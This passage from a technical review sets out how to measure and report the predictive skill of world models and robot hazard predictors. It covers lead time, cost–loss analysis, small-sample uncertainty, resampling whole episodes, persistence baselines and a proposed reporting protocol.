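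EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H).

H is the share of onsets that the learned predictor foresaw, here 0.6, and F is the share of quiet steps on which it raised a false alarm, here 0.0074. The EDI is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for random alarms. With these values of H and F, the learned predictor scores 0.81 however rare the onsets are.

This makes the EDI useful for comparing predictors on data with different hazard rates, but it can also hide a high number of false alarms. With ten times as many quiet steps, there would be 60 false alarms for each onset foreseen instead of six, and people might start to ignore the alarm. The EDI is also undefined for a predictor that never gives an alarm, such as copying on this subset.

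### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the onset of the hazard. The useful part is what remains after the system has processed its data and a person or the robot has responded. If a step lasts 0.2 seconds and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop, a warning one step ahead is too late, even though it counts as a hit.

In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulated runs, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the failure classifier detected toppled blocks at step 28. The 14-step lead overstates how useful the warning was, because a negative V means the robot can no longer prevent the failure. The filter therefore looks one step ahead and acts before V reaches zero.

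Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured the last useful moment directly. They returned a simulated robot to many points in each failed run, let it try again several times from each, and looked for the last point from which it had at least an even chance of success. For one robot policy, only 14 of 66 failures had such a point if the robot simply carried on, typically at step 44 of 220. With a scripted recovery move, 33 failures had one, typically at step 64. A monitor that checked for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but at step 133 on average.

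A timing score should also distinguish early warnings from late ones. Yu and colleagues score how closely their model locates the first unsafe step, giving 1 for an exact match and subtracting 0.2 for each step of error. A warning that comes two steps early therefore scores 0.6, the same as a warning that comes two steps late, after the harm. The model averaged 0.361 on this score, and a rule-based check averaged 0.198.

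If any alarm within a window before the onset counts as a correct prediction, a predictor can score well by chance when the window is wide. In the constructed example, random alarms at the learned predictor's rate would be counted as predicting about 35% of onsets with a 50-step window. Random alarms at the same rate are therefore a good reference for any score that uses a window.

### What a warning is worth

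Meteorologists use the cost–loss model to measure the value of warnings. Protecting against a hazard costs C, and being unprotected when it occurs costs L. If a predictor gives probabilities, the best policy is to protect whenever the probability of the hazard is above C/L. If the loss is 100 times the cost of protection, that threshold is 1%.

Suppose that in the constructed example the agent can pause for one step at a cost of C, which fully prevents the loss from an onset. Once a hazard is visible, the agent responds to it in the same way whichever predictor it uses. The total costs are then:

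- never pausing, which is the result of both "always safe" and "same as now": 20L
- always pausing: 9,800C
- following the learned predictor: 84C + 8L
- following a perfect predictor: 20C.

The value of a forecast is how much it saves compared with the cheaper of the first two policies, divided by how much a perfect forecast would save compared with that same policy. This is the skill formula with cost as the measure. The table sets C to 1.

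| Loss, L | Never pause | Always pause | Learned predictor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 9,800 | 124 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 884 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 9,800 | 8,084 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 9,800 | 16,084 | −0.64 |

The learned predictor is worth following if the loss is between 7 and about 1,200 times the cost of a pause. Below that range, the cost of its false alarms exceeds the losses it prevents. Above it, the agent should always pause, because the losses from the eight missed onsets would exceed the cost of the extra pauses. The predictor's value peaks at 0.59, when the loss is 490 times the cost of a pause. This peak always equals H − F, the score Peirce proposed for Finley's forecasts.

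Percentage correct gives false alarms and missed onsets equal weight. In the cost–loss model, a false alarm costs C, and a missed onset costs L − C more than a hit. Equal weighting is therefore right only if L is exactly twice C, which is true of few safety decisions.

False alarms can also outweigh the benefits of a good monitor. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out when it pays to stop a robot and restart its task. They assumed that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful run and that a failure wastes only time. About 14% of one policy's runs failed. Stopping a failing run at its very first step would save 0.23 resets, while stopping a good run would cost about 1.24. Even a perfect detector could then afford false alarms on only

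(0.14 / 0.86) × (0.23 / 1.24) = 3%

of successful runs. The progress monitor, which detects failures late, could afford 1.0% but gave false alarms on 7.3%. In 15 comparisons covering five kinds of monitor, none was clearly cheaper than never intervening. The researchers did find savings with a weaker policy that failed 34% of the time. If failures could injure someone, L would be much larger and many more false alarms would be acceptable.

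### What a handful of hazards can show

In the constructed example, the learned predictor's accuracy is measured on 10,000 steps, but its recall on onsets is measured on only 20 hazards. It predicted 60% of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. The 200 hazardous steps aren't 200 independent tests, because each hazard lasts ten steps. Even at the low end of the interval, the predictor would be worth following if the loss from a hazard were 100 times the loss from a pause.

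A perfect record on a few events is also weak evidence. If a predictor foresaw all 20 onsets, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Ward and colleagues had nine failed runs, and a monitor that caught all nine could still miss 28% of failures in the long run. In the block-lifting test, Nakamura and colleagues' filter reduced runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10 out of 50. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval for the improvement would be about −1 to 33 percentage points.

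*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a limit on the miss rate that can be guaranteed from a few known hazards. Suppose a filter scores each action for danger, and its threshold is the lowest score among n known hazards. A new hazard from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the chance that it scores lowest and is missed is at most 1/(n + 1). With 20 known hazards, the best possible guarantee is a miss rate of 4.8%, and a guarantee of 1% requires at least 99 hazards.

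This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor filter can meet it by refusing nearly every action. Mootz and colleagues also group similar latents and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all of these safe actions to stop every recorded hazard. The count shows how many of a filter's false alarms come from a latent that doesn't separate safe situations from dangerous ones.

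### When the alarm changes the outcome

A warning that prevents a hazard can look like a false alarm. Suppose the agent in the constructed example pauses at all 84 alarms, and this prevents the 12 hazards that the alarms correctly predicted. The log then contains eight hazards, all without warnings, and 84 apparent false alarms. The predictor's recall on onsets appears to fall from 60% to zero, although the predictor has not changed. Retraining it on this log would teach it to stop giving warnings that prevent hazards.

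In a simulator, researchers can try different actions from the same state. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the full state of the robot and its surroundings at regular intervals, then restored each state and compared what happened when the robot carried on with what happened when it made a recovery move. They ran 128,340 of these continuations. They also replayed 3,000 saved states and found that the robot's movements matched the original runs every time.

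On a real system, developers can first record the predictor's alarms without acting on them. This gives an accurate record, but the method is suitable only where people can accept the hazards that follow. Once the alarm is in use, developers can withhold a small random share of warnings and check whether hazards follow, but this evidence builds up slowly. If they withheld one in ten of the 84 alarms in the example, they would probably see only one real hazard.

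## What should a report of predictive accuracy contain?

A report of predictive accuracy should give the model's score beside the persistence baseline's score on the same data, and the model's skill with a margin of error. It should also specify what the model predicted and how far ahead, compare the model with a stronger baseline, and claim no more than the test supports.

### Existing proposals

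Surazhsky and colleagues make six recommendations for papers on world models:

1. Report copying's score beside every prediction score, using the same formula and targets in the same pass over the data.
2. Report skill with its negative values intact, and apply any pass mark to skill instead of the raw score.
3. State the read-out.
4. Add a row for copying to comparison tables.
5. State whether the test was teacher-forced or open-loop, how far ahead it reached, and which data it used.
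6. Report copying's score at every horizon tested.

This costs little, because the previous observation is already in memory.

For models that predict latents, Maheshwari proposes a shorter rule, to print each score beside the score of the same model without its predictor. Each of these models needs its own reference because each encoder produces its own latents, whereas a copied image can serve as the reference for every model in a table.

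Both proposals concern how to measure prediction. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, discuss what a given measurement can support. They sort evidence into eight levels:

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does the output look realistic? |
| 1 | Does it match the recorded future? |
| 2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? |
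| 3 | Does it obey basic physics? |
| 4 | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? |
| 5 | Does the model predict success or reward correctly? |
| 6 | Does it rank policies in the right order? |
| 7 | Does using it improve decisions? |

Beating a persistence baseline on recorded data is level 1 evidence, however wide the margin. Yu and colleagues reviewed about 40 papers that plausibly make claims about decisions, and found that levels 1 and 7 were the most common. Almost none of the papers measured what they call the exploitability gap, the difference between how well the model predicts a plan optimised inside it will do and how well the plan actually does. If the model predicts a 90% chance of success for the plans the planner ranks highest, and 40% of them succeed, the gap is 50 percentage points.

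They also provide a reporting card with 12 questions, but none covers the score of a copying baseline, so a paper could complete the card without showing that its model beats copying. A paper could also follow all six of Surazhsky and colleagues' recommendations without testing a second action from the same state. The two proposals therefore work best together.

Weather services have had a written standard for much longer. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) approved major changes to it in 2011, according to ECMWF. The current version is the *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (WMO, 2023). For daily forecasts of the upper atmosphere, the manual specifies the variables, the regions, the lead times (every 24 hours up to 240 hours) and a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart. All centres must use the same climatology. For events such as heavy rain, they submit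 raw counts instead of percentages so that others can see the sample size.

The WMO standard is stricter about making scores comparable than about choosing a reference. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* lists chance, persistence and climatology as the usual references for skill. But the compulsory scores for daily forecasts are mainly average error, RMSE and correlation, and do not include skill against persistence. Seasonal forecasters must report skill against climatology, and WMO strongly recommends, but does not require, that they include error bars.

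### A protocol

The table combines these proposals into one procedure and shows where each step comes from.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Fix the target, horizon and read-out | Established in weather forecasting, proposed for world models in 2026 |
| Score copying on the same rows in the same pass | Established as a reference, proposed for latents in 2026 |
| Add a stronger reference that suits the target | Established in principle; matching it to the type of target is a synthesis |
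| Report skill, including negative values | Established formula, proposed for world models in 2026 |
| Resample whole episodes or videos | Established in statistics, used in both 2026 studies of copying |
| Report the high-change cases separately | Used in some studies; making it a standard step is a synthesis |
| State the claim and the level of evidence for it | Proposed in 2026 |

None of the sources proposes all seven steps, so the combination is also a synthesis. Nobody has tested whether it leads researchers to choose better models.

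Researchers should fix the target, horizon and read-out before they see any results, because the choice can change the score considerably, as it did for DINO-WM.

Submitting the copy as if it were a model is a simple check on the scoring code. Its skill must be exactly zero, as it was in all 50 cases that Surazhsky and colleagues checked. Any other result means the two scores came from different data or formulas. The check can't detect that the code copied the wrong frame, because both scores would then use that frame.

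The stronger reference depends on the target:

- For a target that soon loses its resemblance to the present, use damped persistence, or the average at long horizons.
- For moving objects, use constant velocity.
- For a model meant for planning, use a second predictor trained without actions.

Any average or coefficient in the baseline should come from the training data. Researchers should choose the baseline in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever one their model beats by the most.

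A report needs to include negative skill scores because removing them or replacing them with zero inflates the average. A model that scores 0.5 on one task and −4 on another averages −1.75, but replacing the −4 with zero would raise its average to 0.25.

The order of averaging matters too. Suppose a model has a squared error of 2 in each of two episodes, while copying has an error of 1 in the quiet episode and 10 in the active one. The model's skills are −1 and 0.8, which average −0.1. Adding up the errors first gives 1 − 4/11 = 0.64. The first method gives the episodes equal weight and the second gives more weight to the active one, so a report should say which it uses. (WMO's centres average squared errors before taking the square root.)

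### Resampling whole episodes

Predictions from the same recording share a scene and often the same mistakes, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 predictions from separate recordings. Treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small.

Maheshwari deals with this by resampling whole videos. For the 704 household videos described earlier, the calculation has four steps:

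1. Draw 704 videos at random, allowing repeats, and keep every trial from each.
2. Calculate the accuracy of the model and of copying on this draw, and take the difference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The world model and the persistence baseline have to use the same sample of videos, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores, and most of this effect cancels out in the difference between them.

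The margin of error for V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy was ±0.005 when trials were treated as independent and ±0.011 when they were grouped by video. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the 27,000 trials gave about as much precision as 6,000 independent ones. Grouping the videos by the person in them widened the margin slightly more, to ±0.012, which suggests that the video was the right unit to group by.

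Weather forecasters also resample blocks of time. The WMO suggests three-day blocks, because forecasts for neighbouring days tend to have similar errors. The Diebold–Mariano test described earlier is an alternative for a single long series.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test data. A model retrained from a different random starting point might score differently, and measuring that difference requires repeated training runs. Resampling is also less reliable with few episodes, such as the 21 in the PushT test.

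### Reporting the high-change cases

An average over data in which little usually changes can hide how a model performs when something does change. Surazhsky and colleagues therefore scored DINO-WM's images separately on the half of the test with the most motion.

Selecting cases with a lot of change also selects the cases where copying does worst, so a model can have higher skill on such a subset without predicting it any better. Suppose a model has a squared error of 1 everywhere, while copying has an error of 0.5 in the quiet half of the cases and 4 in the active half. The model's skill is −1 in the quiet half, 0.75 in the active half and 0.56 overall, even though it predicts both halves equally well. A report should therefore give the skill and the raw errors for both halves.

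Researchers should set the cutoff from the true observations before looking at the model's errors. For hazards, the onset scores described earlier are more useful, because a large change in the image is the wrong criterion.

### A filled-in report

The table applies the protocol to three published results. The first two columns use Surazhsky and colleagues' measurements of DINO-WM in PushT, along with the LPIPS that Zhou and colleagues published. The last column uses Maheshwari's results for the smaller V-JEPA 2 model.

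| | DINO-WM, latents | DINO-WM, images | V-JEPA 2, choosing the next clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Variance explained, per patch | LPIPS | Accuracy |
| Horizon | One step (five frames) | One step (five frames) | 1 to 4 seconds |
| Test data | 1,024 windows, 21 episodes | 1,024 windows, 21 episodes | 27,000 trials, 704 videos |
| Model | 0.972 | 0.0070 | 0.424 |
| Copying | 0.854 | 0.0352 | 0.396 |
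| Ceiling | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Skill against copying | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 95% interval | 0.795 to 0.823 | 0.789 to 0.812 | Accuracy gain of 0.021 to 0.036 |
| Skill against damped persistence | 0.80 (estimated) | Missing | Missing |
| Skill in the high-change half | Missing | 0.83 | Missing |
| Skill at separate horizons | Missing | Missing | −0.10 at 1 second, 0.14 at 4 seconds |
| Comparison with an action-blind predictor | Missing | Missing | Does not apply |
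| Level of evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interval for images covers only the uncertainty in the score for copying, because Zhou and colleagues gave no margin of error for their score. Surazhsky and colleagues got the 0.83 by running the model themselves. The estimate for damped persistence assumes stationary latents and shrinks every patch towards one shared average.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends marking a safety claim as incomplete if any required information is missing, so that nobody interprets the gap generously. By that standard, the table supports the claim that DINO-WM predicts most of the visual change one step ahead in PushT, but a claim about longer horizons or the effects of actions would be incomplete because of the missing entries.

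### When copying is almost perfect

As the navigation results showed, skill is unstable when copying leaves very little error. In the example where copying explained 99.62% of the variance, a model that explained 99.70% would have a skill of 1 − 0.30/0.38 = 0.21. If a second training run explained 99.50%, only 0.2 percentage points less, the skill would be 1 − 0.50/0.38 = −0.32, which is clearly worse than copying.

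A report should give an interval for skill, because the raw score alone would hide the difference between the model and copying. If the interval includes zero, the test doesn't show whether the model is better than copying. A longer horizon or more active recordings would give the model more to predict.

### Targets that inflate skill

A developer can raise skill by adding a fast-changing but easily predicted component to the latent. Surazhsky and colleagues give a step counter and a copy of the action as examples.

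Suppose copying has a squared error of 1 and a model has a squared error of 0.9, for a skill of 0.1. The developer then adds a counter that rises by 3 at every step. Copying is always wrong by 3 on the counter, which raises its squared error by 9, to 10. The model learns to add 3, so its error stays at 0.9. Its skill is now 1 − 0.9/10 = 0.91, although it predicts the rest of the environment no better than before.

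A constant-velocity reference also predicts a steady rise perfectly, so it would expose the counter but not a copied action, which can change unpredictably. Reporting skill separately for each part of the latent would help with both. A stronger safeguard is to score every model on a target that its developer didn't train, such as an object's measured position.

Each weather centre builds its own estimate of the current atmosphere, called an analysis. The World Meteorological Organization requires centres to score most upper-air forecasts against both their own analysis and a shared set of weather-balloon measurements. World model developers could likewise report skill on both their own latents and a shared physical quantity.

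### Decoder errors

Some of DINO-WM's rivals may have scored worse than a copy of the previous image because their predictions pass through a decoder and the copy doesn't. Researchers can check this by decoding the previous latent as well as the true next one. Suppose the image decoded from R3M's previous latent had an LPIPS of 0.060 in PushT. R3M's prediction, at 0.045, would then be considerably better than the decoded copy, and the decoder would explain why it scored worse than the original copy.

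DINO-WM's decoded copy scored 0.0375, close to the undecoded copy's 0.0352, so its decoder makes little difference to the comparison. Nobody has published the decoded copy's score for R3M.

### Weak references

A correctly calculated skill score can still make a model look better than it is if the reference is weak. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that make long-term forecasts of seasonal data but compare their models only with methods that ignore the seasons. Copying a driving scene forward without accounting for the car's own motion is a weak reference for a similar reason.

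It's safest to keep copying in every report, so that results remain comparable, and to add the strongest simple reference for the particular data.

### Is there a skill level that makes a model safe to use?

None of these proposals gives evidence for a single skill threshold for deployment, and earlier examples show how one could fail. The ResNet world model in Wall would have passed even a demanding threshold on image skill, yet it rarely reached its goal. In the constructed hazard example, the only predictor that gave any warning would have failed a threshold of zero.

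Yu and colleagues suggest pass marks for tests closer to the decision. For robots that handle objects, they would require a model to order the effects of actions correctly at least 70% of the time, rank at least 75% of policy pairs correctly, and have a calibration error of at most 0.15 in its predicted chances of success. They call these numbers illustrative and advise researchers to set their own before testing.

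They accept that the full set of tests is impractical on real robots and suggest a minimum that researchers could report now. It consists of a few tasks restarted from matching positions with different actions, a comparison of three to five policies of clearly different strength, and a check of whether the plans the model rates highest actually work.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) proposes a stricter requirement for world models used as simulators. The highest level of this requirement is for developers to show that success in the model correlates with success in reality, within a stated range of conditions. A skill threshold would need the same kind of support. Developers would have to measure skill and real outcomes for many models on the same task, choose a cutoff, and then check it on models not used to choose it.
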